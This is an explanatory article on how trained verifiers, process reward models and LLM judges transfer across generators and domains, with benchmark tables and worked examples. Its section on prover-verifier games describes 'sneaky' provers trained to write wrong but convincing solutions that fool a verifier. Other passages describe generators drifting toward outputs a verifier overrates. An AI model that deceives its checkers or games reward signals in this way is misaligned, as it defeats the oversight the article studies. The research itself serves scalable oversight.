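# Do verifiers transfer? How checkers trained on one AI model's outputs perform on other models and in other domains

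## What a verifier is and what transfer means

A verifier is an AI model that judges whether another model's output is correct or acceptable. The other model is called the generator, though some papers call it the "solver" or "policy". Both are usually large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. People use verifiers because language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Most verifiers learn from labelled outputs that particular generators produced on a particular subject, very often mathematics. A verifier transfers if it still works on outputs from a generator absent from its training data, or on a different subject.

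In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. How many does each person get? A generator might write that four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, and that 96 divided by 16 is 6. On another try it might misread "two dozen" as "a dozen", divide 48 by 16 and answer 3. A verifier reads the problem and one attempt, without an answer key, and returns a number between 0 and 1, perhaps 0.94 for the first attempt and 0.08 for the second. A program that compares the final number with a key is called a rule-based checker. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers are hard to apply where no reference answer exists.

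The trained verifier goes back to two OpenAI papers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K and showed that using a verifier to pick among 100 attempts helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a verifier on PRM800K, a dataset researchers still use in 2026, with 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps. Both teams tested their verifiers on the same generator that had supplied the training solutions, so their results are only limited evidence of how the verifiers would perform on other generators.

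### What verifiers are for

The simplest use of a verifier is to choose among a generator's answers. In best-of-N, the generator produces N attempts at a question and the system keeps the one with the highest verifier score. In a weighted majority vote, the system adds up the scores of attempts that reach the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The two methods can disagree. Suppose three attempts at the cookie problem answer 6, with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and two answer 3, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Best-of-N returns 3 because the verifier overrated one attempt, while the weighted vote returns 6, by 1.5 to 1.1. More attempts help only up to a point. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose until about 400 attempts per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

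Developers also use verifier scores in training, either to choose which model-written solutions to train on or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights to earn higher scores. Reinforcement learning tests the verifier more severely, because the generator shifts toward outputs that the verifier overrates.

Another use for verifiers is overseeing work that people cannot check themselves, or cannot check fast enough. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes proof checking as a bottleneck now that AI systems write long and difficult proofs. A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, and translating it into a language that a computer can check takes expert effort. Verifiers might also help people indirectly. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that as a model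 was trained to write solutions a small verifier could check, people with limited time also judged those solutions more accurately.

Oversight depends on transfer, which selection does not always require. A verifier used for oversight is trained on labels for work that somebody could check, but it then has to judge outputs that nobody has labelled, often from a newer and stronger generator.

### Kinds of verifier, and where their labels come from

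An outcome reward model scores a whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be right. Its labels are cheap. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training problem and marked each one correct if its final answer matched the key. The cheapness has a cost in noise. A solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and the key itself can be wrong. One of the three GSM8K examples that the paper prints adds a stray 3 to a count of sodas and arrives at 11 left over, where the right answer is 14. A verifier trained on that key learns to mark the correct solution down. (Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain an error that serious.)

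A process reward model scores each step of a solution. For PRM800K, human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and training used the labels up to the first mistake. To get one score for the whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest step score instead. The choice matters for long solutions. If ten steps each score 0.95, the product is 0.60 and the minimum is 0.95.

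Human step labels are expensive, so later teams automated the labelling. One method restarts a generator many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right final answer. This measures how likely the step is to lead to the right answer more than whether the step is valid. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two because a logically correct step does not always make a correct final answer more likely. Another method uses a larger language model to label the steps. Lee and colleagues, for example, use step labels from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for 14 subjects.

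Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs mechanically, to label the steps of proofs. A model wrote each step in both prose and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version compiled. The researchers labelled the prose step matching the first Lean failure as the first faulty step, and a second model identified failures that concerned only the formal syntax. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotators, but the labels are noisy. In an audit of 60 steps flagged for the two most common mathematical errors, an AI judge considered 26 sound.

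Both outcome and process models can be discriminative or generative. A discriminative verifier outputs only a score. Engineers usually build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a part that predicts a number. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its score is the probability of "Yes" versus "No" at the end, averaged over several written checks. Training one requires examples of checking, which question banks don't include. The usual method, consensus filtering, is to have an existing model write many checks and keep those whose verdicts match the known labels.

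A judge is a language model that states in words which of two answers is better, or whether a single answer is acceptable. Many judges are given only a prompt and no special training. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train a judge. A teacher model compares pairs of answers and explains its choices, and the developers sort the explanations by whether the teacher chose the answer that was actually better. The judge then learns to imitate the good explanations (supervised fine-tuning), to prefer them over the bad ones (direct preference optimization), or both. Some newer judges are trained without a teacher, using reinforcement learning from the correct verdicts alone.

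### Response shift, question shift and domain shift

A verifier learns from questions paired with responses, whatever the source of the labels. Singh and colleagues treat the questions and responses as draws from two distributions. The question distribution, Q, covers subject and difficulty, and the response distribution, R, covers style, typical content and the quirks of a model family. For a verifier that reads one response at a time, training inputs come from Q(train) × R(train), and inputs in use come from Q(test) × R(test).

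Response shift occurs when R changes but Q stays the same, as when a new generator answers the same sort of algebra problems. Question shift occurs when the questions are new or harder but belong to the same subject. Domain shift is a change in the subject or the type of task, such as from algebra to contract law.

The product notation slightly oversimplifies, because a generator writes its response to a particular question. Harder questions lead to longer solutions and different mistakes, and a new subject changes nearly everything about the text. Domain shift therefore almost always brings response shift with it, although response shift can occur alone.

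The damage from a shift depends on what the verifier has learned. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that a small verifier worked well even with a much larger generator, and suspected that it used "relatively coarse heuristics to discriminate between solutions from a given generator". If one generator's wrong solutions tend to ramble, for example, a verifier could score well by penalising rambling, but it would be useless on a generator whose wrong solutions are concise.

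Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turn this worry into mathematics. Their "simple" verifier has an error rate of at most ε on reasoning from the distribution it trained on. Learning one is cheap. If the right verifier is among H candidates, then

(1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

labelled solutions are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ. For a million candidates, with ε and δ both at 5 percent, that comes to about 340. But the guarantee lapses once the responses come from elsewhere, and "elsewhere" includes the same generator trying again after a rejection.

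Their "trustable" verifier accepts no faulty reasoning on most questions, whatever the source of the reasoning. This handles response shift but not question or domain shift, because "most questions" still refers to the training distribution. Such a verifier can also need a very large number of training examples. If it must accept most of the correct solutions to a question, and not only a few reference ones, the number of examples can grow in proportion to H, the number of candidate verifiers, instead of its logarithm. For a million candidates, that means something like a million examples instead of a few hundred. Some classes of verifier have extra structure that reduces the number, but nobody knows whether language models have anything like it.

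### Trained on a generator, or in competition with it

The phrase "trained against one generator" usually means only that the verifier's training solutions came from that generator, which stays fixed. It can also mean that the verifier and generator trained in competition, each adjusting to the other.

The competitive version comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil et al., 2021). A powerful but untrusted prover is rewarded for convincing a weaker verifier of some answer, right or wrong, and the verifier is rewarded for reaching the right answer. Verifiers trained alongside fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

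Kirchner and colleagues applied the prover-verifier game to grade-school mathematics, using models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, the verifier first learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions in a mix produced by earlier provers. The prover then trains in two roles, earning reward for correct and convincing solutions as the "helpful" prover and for incorrect but convincing ones as the "sneaky" prover. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to attack and the sneaky solutions became subtler. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates problem-solving from the game. A solver supplies the answer, and a faithful and a sneaky "translator" write proofs that the verifier has to tell apart.

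A verifier from such a contest has been trained on many more kinds of deceptive error than one trained only on a generator's ordinary output, so one might expect it to transfer better. However, Kirchner and colleagues formally define soundness as rejecting every incorrect solution from provers of the same model class as the helpful one, so the definition doesn't cover provers of other classes.

PRM800K is somewhere in between. Lightman and colleagues retrained their verifier several times during data collection and sent labellers wrong solutions that the verifier had rated highly. The dataset therefore contains more convincing mistakes than a random sample would have, although the generator never adapted to the verifier as it would in a contest.

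### One verifier, two generators

Measuring transfer takes some care, because a verifier's usefulness depends on the generator too. Let p be the share of a generator's outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Among the accepted outputs, the share that is correct (the precision) is

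t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p)).

Verifier gain is this share minus p. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in a study of 37 models.

A hypothetical verifier accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones. Given 1,000 outputs from a generator that is right 30 percent of the time, it accepts 270 of the 300 correct outputs and 140 of the 700 wrong ones, so 270 of the 410 accepted outputs, about 66 percent, are correct. Given 1,000 outputs from a generator that is right 80 percent of the time, it accepts 720 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones, so about 95 percent of the accepted outputs are correct. The last row of the table assumes that the stronger generator's errors are also subtler, so the verifier accepts half of them.

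| Generator accuracy | False acceptance rate | Correct among accepted | Verifier gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 66% | 36 points | 70 points |
| 80% | 20% | 95% | 15 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 50% | 88% | 8 points | 20 points |

The gain falls by more than half between the first row and the second, even though the verifier's error rates are the same, because the stronger generator makes fewer mistakes to correct.

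*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that if a system keeps sampling and submits one of the accepted outputs at random, its accuracy approaches the verifier's precision but never exceeds it. With only four attempts per question, and all questions equally hard, the weaker generator in the table would reach about 58 percent instead of 66, because on some questions the verifier would accept none of the attempts.

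The assumption that stronger models make subtler errors is realistic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, to check mathematics solutions. It rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Software tests also miss more errors from stronger models. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing the original tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. All these generators are far behind the leading models of December 2026, so the figures will be out of date, but the trend probably still holds.

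Neither of those checkers was trained on an older generator's outputs. Qwen2.5-72B was only prompted to act as a checker, and a software test involves no training. Their false acceptance rates rose because the errors were harder to catch. A trained verifier would face the same difficulty, in addition to any problem with transfer.

Sometimes the only problem is an outdated cutoff. Iyengar also tested 19 reward models on 500 competition mathematics problems. With a fixed cutoff, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong. When Iyengar reset the cutoff for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, the count fell to 9 of 19, about what chance would produce.

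So a fall in verifier gain on a new generator does not by itself prove that transfer has failed. To tell whether the training data caused the fall, researchers need to test the old verifier on the new generator against one trained on that generator's outputs. If the retrained verifier does no better, the old training data did not cause the fall.

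## Mathematics step-checkers applied to other models' solutions

Training a process reward model for every generator is expensive, so developers often reuse one trained on another model's solutions. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in mathematics. They used seven openly available process reward models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, to guide generators from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, and AIME24, the much harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

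Each verifier's developers retrained a language model, called the base model, to score steps. One or more models, called source generators, wrote the training solutions. The last two columns of the table show how results on MATH-500 changed as the computing budget for a step-by-step search steered by the verifier grew from 4 to 256 attempts.

| Verifier | Base model | Source generator | Search with Llama-3.1-8B | Search with Qwen2.5-7B |
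|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | Below majority vote | Poor |
| RLHFlow-Mistral 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Below majority vote | Poor |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Below majority vote | Poor |
| Skywork 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math | Large gains | Poor |
| Skywork 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math | Large gains | Steady gains |
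| Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math, same sizes | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Large gains | Steady gains |

Three of the seven verifiers did worse than majority voting when they guided searches with Llama-3.1-8B. Majority voting samples many solutions and returns the most common answer without using a verifier, so a verifier that does worse wastes computing power.

On AIME24, even the better verifiers gave only moderate gains. As the budget grew, the generators solved many more problems on at least one attempt, but the verifiers often failed to lead the system to those correct answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models generalise poorly across generators and tasks, especially hard tasks.

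### Why search suffers more than best-of-N

In beam search, the generator writes, say, 16 candidate first steps. The verifier scores them, the system keeps the best four, and the generator writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

A bad verifier has fewer chances to do damage in best-of-N, which uses it only once, on finished solutions. Even random scores would return a solution of the generator's average quality. The search above discards three quarters of the candidates at every step and never recovers them. If a mismatched verifier has a 5 percent chance at each step of discarding the last sound line of reasoning, the search loses every sound line about 26 percent of the time over six steps.

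The results fit this account. Best-of-N beat search most of the time with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers, but search did better with the Skywork and Qwen verifiers. Liu and colleagues describe the failed searches as stuck in local optima, where each step looks like the best one available but the path leads to a wrong answer.

The better method also depends on the generator's size. In the Qwen2.5 family, search helped the small models most, while best-of-N worked better for the large ones. The researchers suggest that large models reason well enough without step-by-step selection. If so, a developer whose generator is strong and whose verifier may not suit it has two reasons to prefer best-of-N.

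### Length bias

The two RLHFlow verifiers are the clearest example of what a verifier can pick up from the model that wrote its training solutions. They share a base model, but one was trained on a Mistral model's solutions and the other on a DeepSeek model's. The Mistral solutions averaged 237 tokens (words or pieces of words), with 47 per step, while the DeepSeek solutions averaged 333 tokens, with 58 per step.

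Liu and colleagues then ran searches with the same generator and budget, and those that used the DeepSeek-trained verifier produced nearly twice as many tokens. The gap was smaller in the training data, where the DeepSeek solutions were about 40 percent longer. Search may amplify the bias because a slight preference for longer steps can affect the choice at every step, but the researchers did not test this.

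In one of their examples, the problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. With the Mistral-trained verifier, the generator wrongly stated that 220 is a multiple of 30, tripled it and answered 660. The verifier scored the step presenting 660 as the solution at 0.87, although 660 contains two sixes. That run took 890 tokens. With the DeepSeek-trained verifier, the generator tried 200, 220, 2200, 2020 and 22000 before reaching the correct answer, 2220, after 2,419 tokens.

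The second run may have succeeded because it kept trying candidates for longer, rather than because its verifier was better at spotting mistakes. That verifier gave 0.89 to a step claiming that a number must end in 0 to be even, and both verifiers gave their final answers the same score, 0.81. Longer searches do not reliably improve accuracy, though. Searches with the 7B Qwen verifier used more tokens than searches with the 7B Skywork verifier but reached nearly the same accuracy.

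Apart from the problem with length, some verifiers marked down correct steps, located the error in the wrong place or missed it altogether. In a geometry problem, a generator divided by the wrong side of a right triangle, and the verifier gave that step 0.90 and the resulting wrong answer 0.99. These failures appeared on both AIME24 and MATH, whose questions the verifiers had trained on, so question shift cannot fully explain them.

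A survey of reward models by Qiyuan Liu and colleagues describes CoLD, a method intended to remove length bias. It adds a penalty for length and trains the verifier together with a second component that estimates the remaining bias.

### Source generator, base model or labels?

The verifiers in the table differ in more than their source generators, and response shift is a less convincing explanation for the failures than it first appears. None of the seven was trained on Llama 3 solutions, so all of them faced a response shift when they judged Llama-3.1-8B, yet four still helped. With the best combination of verifier and search method, Llama-3.1-8B solved 80.6 percent of MATH-500, against 66.4 percent with a majority vote. The researchers explored the combinations on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the 80.6 percent figure but is unlikely to account for the whole 14-point gain.

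Verifiers also did not work much better on solutions from related models. The RLHFlow verifiers are built on Llama-3.1-8B and still failed on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions. The small Skywork verifier was trained partly on Qwen solutions, yet it helped the Llama generator and not the Qwen one, probably because the Llama generator was weaker. It solved 50 percent of MATH-500 in a single attempt, against 77 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, so it left more easy mistakes for a small verifier to catch.

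The successful verifiers all have a base model from the Qwen2.5-Math series. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that this explains the verifiers' success. They point out that a verifier with a Qwen2.5-Math base, trained on OpenAI's human-labelled dataset PRM800K, generalised better than verifiers with Mistral or Llama bases. Its training solutions came from neither Qwen nor Llama.

Label quality is another possible explanation. Qwen's developers used a language model to remove wrong steps that automatic labelling had marked as correct, which seems to have made the verifiers' highest scores more trustworthy. When the system kept the solution whose weakest step scored highest, the 7B Qwen verifier reached 87.4 percent on MATH-500, almost the same as a majority vote over the candidate solutions (87.6). The 7B Skywork verifier reached only 83.0 percent, against 86.8 for a majority vote.

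The verifiers that failed in search are also poor at finding errors in general. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports their scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can locate the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and on correct ones, so a verifier cannot do well by accepting everything. The PRM800K verifier with a Qwen base scored 56.5, and the Skywork verifiers scored 42.1 (7B) and 36.4 (1.5B). Math-Shepherd scored 31.5, RLHFlow-Mistral 28.4 and RLHFlow-DeepSeek 26.6.

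On grade-school problems, RLHFlow-DeepSeek accepted 98 percent of correct solutions but found the first error in only 24 percent of wrong ones. A verifier that locates so few errors would work poorly with almost any generator.

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH rose with the logarithm of this error-finding ability, which suggests a general skill that carries over between generators. But when Qiyuan Liu and colleagues ran six verifiers with two generators, the verifiers' ranking changed from one generator to the other. Skywork 7B came first in four of the six tests despite its moderate ProcessBench score. So some of a verifier's usefulness seems to depend on the generator, though these comparisons don't measure how much.

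### A weaker model's data, a stronger generator

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled more of these factors in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. All the verifiers in their main experiments had the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the team made the training data itself. A generator wrote 15 solutions to each problem, and the same generator then wrote 16 continuations from each step, which the team used to label the steps automatically.

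The usual "soft" label for a step is the share of continuations that succeed. The usual "hard" label is 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. The entropy-regularised label lies between the two:

label = (1/η) × ln(average of e^(η × r))

Here r is 1 for a continuation that reaches the right answer and 0 for one that doesn't, and a larger η gives a higher label. Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations succeed. The soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The new label is 0.48 with η = 2, which is used for the Mistral data, and 0.86 with η = 10, which is used for the DeepSeek data.

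The team used each verifier first on its source generator and then on a stronger one. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for the entropy-regularised verifiers. The last column shows the gain divided by the generator's single-attempt error rate, because a stronger generator leaves less room for improvement.

| Training data from | Generator in the test | One attempt | Best of 64 | Share of errors removed |
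|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | The same model | 29.4% | 41.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | The same model | 42.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0% | 57.0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2% | 70.4% | 12% |

The verifiers still helped the stronger generators, but less than they helped their own generators. The difference was larger on GSM8K, where the Mistral-trained verifier removed 52 percent of its own generator's errors and 21 percent of DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's.

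Zhang and colleagues suggest a cause besides style. If a Mistral model reaches a valid but difficult step and then nearly always fails, the step gets a low label. A stronger generator might finish easily from there, but the verifier has learned to mark the step down. Such labels reflect the source generator's ability as well as the step itself, so some loss of transfer is inherent. Labels that record whether a step is logically valid don't have this problem, which may be part of why the PRM800K verifier did well.

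Outcome reward models transferred less well than process reward models. On Mistral's own solutions, the outcome model's accuracy kept rising as the number of attempts increased to 64. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's GSM8K solutions, its accuracy peaked at 89.1 percent with 8 attempts and fell to 88.1 percent with 64, slightly below the generator's accuracy with a single attempt. The process models' accuracy did not decline in this way. The differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that step labels transfer better than outcome labels.

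The experiment did not include an otherwise identical verifier trained on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's own solutions, so it cannot isolate the effect of response shift. The gains may be smaller only because the stronger generator's errors are harder to catch. Singh and colleagues ran this kind of controlled comparison with judges, which the next section describes.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

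Two verifiers can share a base model, training data and training objective and still transfer differently, because of how they compute the score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs. An explicit reward model attaches a small scoring component to the language model's internal representation of the whole response. An implicit reward model has no such component. Its score for a response y to a question x is

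β × ln(probability of y given x after training / probability of y given x before training),

where β is a fixed constant. If training makes a response 100 times more likely, for example, the response scores 4.6β. Any language model fine-tuned from an earlier version can provide such scores, which makes the method convenient.

The drawback is that the score depends on exact wording. Training raises the probability of the particular tokens in good responses. A paraphrase uses different tokens that share the same total probability, so its score can fall. The explicit model's internal representation largely captures meaning, so a paraphrase of a good response tends to score well under that model too.

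Razin and colleagues showed this with a simple task. They trained both designs to score statements of agreement above statements of disagreement, and both ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2 percent right. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the implicit models were not choosing at random but ranking nearly all the paraphrased pairs backwards.

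The researchers then trained both designs on mathematics or on general chat, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the share of response pairs each design ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |
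| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The two designs performed about equally well on the original mathematics dataset, so testing only there would not have revealed that the implicit models did barely better than chance when the wording changed. Implicit models do not always transfer worse, however, since the chat-trained ones did better than the explicit models on mathematics and code.

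Razin and colleagues tested implicit and explicit models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models recognised valid routes with 99.3 percent accuracy, slightly better than the explicit models, but could not write any. This is evidence against a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models have the harder job because they must learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them.

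A new generator makes different mistakes as well as wording its responses differently. Qiyuan Liu and colleagues cite a more direct test by Lin and colleagues. In that test, implicit models lost up to 7 percent in accuracy on responses from a different generator and generalised worse than explicit ones. All these experiments used scores for whole responses, and the results might differ for step-by-step scores.

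### Looking up similar examples

Zhu and colleagues tried to make one verifier work more widely by adding solved examples to its input. To counter question shift, their system searches a library for the questions most similar to the given problem and puts them, with their labelled solutions, at the start of the input. To counter response shift, it then searches the solutions of similar questions for steps that resemble the one under review, and adds those too. The library draws on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's training data. The verifier is built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was trained on PRM800K.

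Using both searches raised the average ProcessBench score from 59.9 to 65.8. The question search alone raised it to 65.0 and the step search alone to 63.0, so adding the step search, which is aimed at response shift, to the question search gained only 0.8 points. This may be partly because similar questions already come with useful example steps.

The gain of 5.9 points is moderate. The earlier PRM800K verifier had the same base model and training data as the version without retrieval and scored 56.5, so differences in training procedure alone can change the score by more than 3 points.

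The gains also varied across the test's subsets, from 9.0 points on GSM8K, which has the easiest questions, to 3.6 on MATH. They were 4.4 on OlympiadBench and 6.4 on Omni-MATH, both collections of olympiad-level problems. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, but the library also includes GSM8K problems from Math-Shepherd, so retrieval may have helped on GSM8K by supplying similar questions that the training data lacked. The library has no comparable set of problems for the harder competitions. Zhu and colleagues also warn that their search matches questions by the similarity of their text, and questions with similar wording can need quite different mathematics.

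The retrieval verifier is stricter than the earlier PRM800K verifier. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 53 percent of wrong solutions, compared with 30 percent for the PRM800K verifier, but it passed only 63 percent of correct solutions, compared with 86 percent. That could help someone auditing proofs but hurt a search with only a few sound lines of reasoning, which the verifier might reject. Zhu and colleagues measured only error-finding, so it is unclear whether retrieval would have fixed the searches that did worse than a majority vote.

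## Judges trained on older models' answers and tested on newer ones

Singh and colleagues trained two versions of each judge, one on answers from older, weaker generators and one on answers from newer, stronger ones. They then tested both versions on both kinds of answer to separate the effect of response shift from that of harder errors.

### The generators and the judges

The main experiments used DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine open models answered each problem 20 times, and the researchers used a gap in accuracy to divide them into weak and strong groups. The four weak models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Ministral-8B) were right 17 to 26 percent of the time, and the five strong ones 42 to 50 percent. The weak models date from June to October 2024 and the strong ones from September 2024 to March 2025, so the split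 matches age only roughly. The strong group also includes much larger models, up to 70 billion parameters.

The judges compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, from the same generator. If the two answers came from different generators, a judge could score well by recognising the better model's style. A generator that got a question right on all 20 attempts, or wrong on all 20, could not supply such a pair, which removed 35 to 64 percent of the questions, depending on the generator. The weak and strong sets used the same questions, so neither had easier problems.

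The judges were built on Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and none was trained on its own base model's answers. For the two judges built on Mistral models, the weak versions were trained on answers from Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the strong versions on answers from Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. These are successive generations of the same three families, so the response shift is fairly mild. A judge's performance might drop more on a family absent from its training data, or on the leading models of December 2026, which are far stronger than any of these.

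GPT-4o, the teacher model, wrote several explanations and verdicts for each pair. The researchers trained judges with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the good explanations, direct preference optimization (DPO) between good and bad ones, or a combination of the two. They kept only pairs on which GPT-4o had produced both right and wrong verdicts, so that every recipe used the same material. Each version of a judge was trained on about 70,000 samples.

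Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers showed them each pair in both orders and gave credit only when the judge picked the right answer both times. On this measure, called consistent accuracy, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0 percent and one that guesses at random scores 25 percent. Each test had 2,500 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about 2 points either way, so a small difference between two judges could be due to chance.

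### Four accuracies and the differences between them

The table shows consistent accuracy for the Ministral-8B judge with the combined recipe, on questions absent from its training.

| Ministral-8B judge | Tested on weak answers | Tested on strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 33.81% | 29.14% |
| Trained on weak answers | 56.72% | 53.26% |
| Trained on strong answers | 58.82% | 60.86% |

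All the paper's measures of response shift are differences between the four accuracies in the last two rows. A(weak, strong) is the accuracy of a judge trained on weak answers and tested on strong ones, and the other three follow the same notation.

| Measure | Definition | This judge |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak) | −3.46 |
| RefreshAdvantage | A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong) | +7.60 |
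| BackCompatibility | A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak) | +2.10 |
| CompatibilityShift | A(strong, weak) − A(strong, strong) | −2.04 |

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy between old answers and new ones. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on new answers by replacing the old judge with a retrained one, and BackCompatibility is the change in accuracy on old answers from the same replacement. CompatibilityShift is the difference between the retrained judge's accuracy on old answers and on new ones.

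### What stale training data costs

The next table gives the DeepScaleR results, in percentage points, for all nine combinations of judge and recipe. The last column is the retraining gain minus the change on old answers, calculated before rounding.

| Judge | Recipe | Old judge: strong minus weak answers | Retraining gain on strong answers | Change on weak answers | Gain minus change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
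| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Combined | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 | 5.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Combined | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-24B | Combined | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 | 8.8 |

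Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones. Retraining helped every time, by at most 2 points with supervised fine-tuning alone and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the other training methods. A team would have to weigh these gains against the price of retraining, which a later section estimates.

Singh and colleagues also write that larger judges benefit more from fresh data, and they credit the 7.6-point gain to the 24B judge trained with DPO. The accuracies in their appendix show that Ministral-8B made that gain, when trained with the combined recipe. With DPO alone, the 24B judge gained 4.4 points, about the same as Ministral-8B and less than Llama-3.1-8B. So the DeepScaleR results give no good reason to think that larger judges benefit more from fresh data.

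Judges trained on older models' answers still did far better than untrained ones. On strong answers, the Ministral-8B judge in the example scored 29 percent untrained, 53 percent when trained on older data and 61 percent when trained on newer data. The older data thus gave about three quarters of the improvement that the newer data gave. That share was between 76 and 98 percent in the other combinations, except for the Llama judge trained with DPO, where it was 47 percent. Part of the improvement may have little to do with finding errors, since a judge also scores higher on this measure by learning to give the same verdict whichever order the answers appear in.

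The training recipe mattered more than the age of the data, at least for the Mistral judges. A Ministral-8B judge trained with the combined recipe on older data beat one trained with supervised fine-tuning on newer data by 9 points on strong answers.

### Harder answers or failed transfer?

FutureProof is a poor measure of transfer, because strong generators' answers may be harder for any judge to assess. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators often contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong ones tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution, so it looks well constructed.

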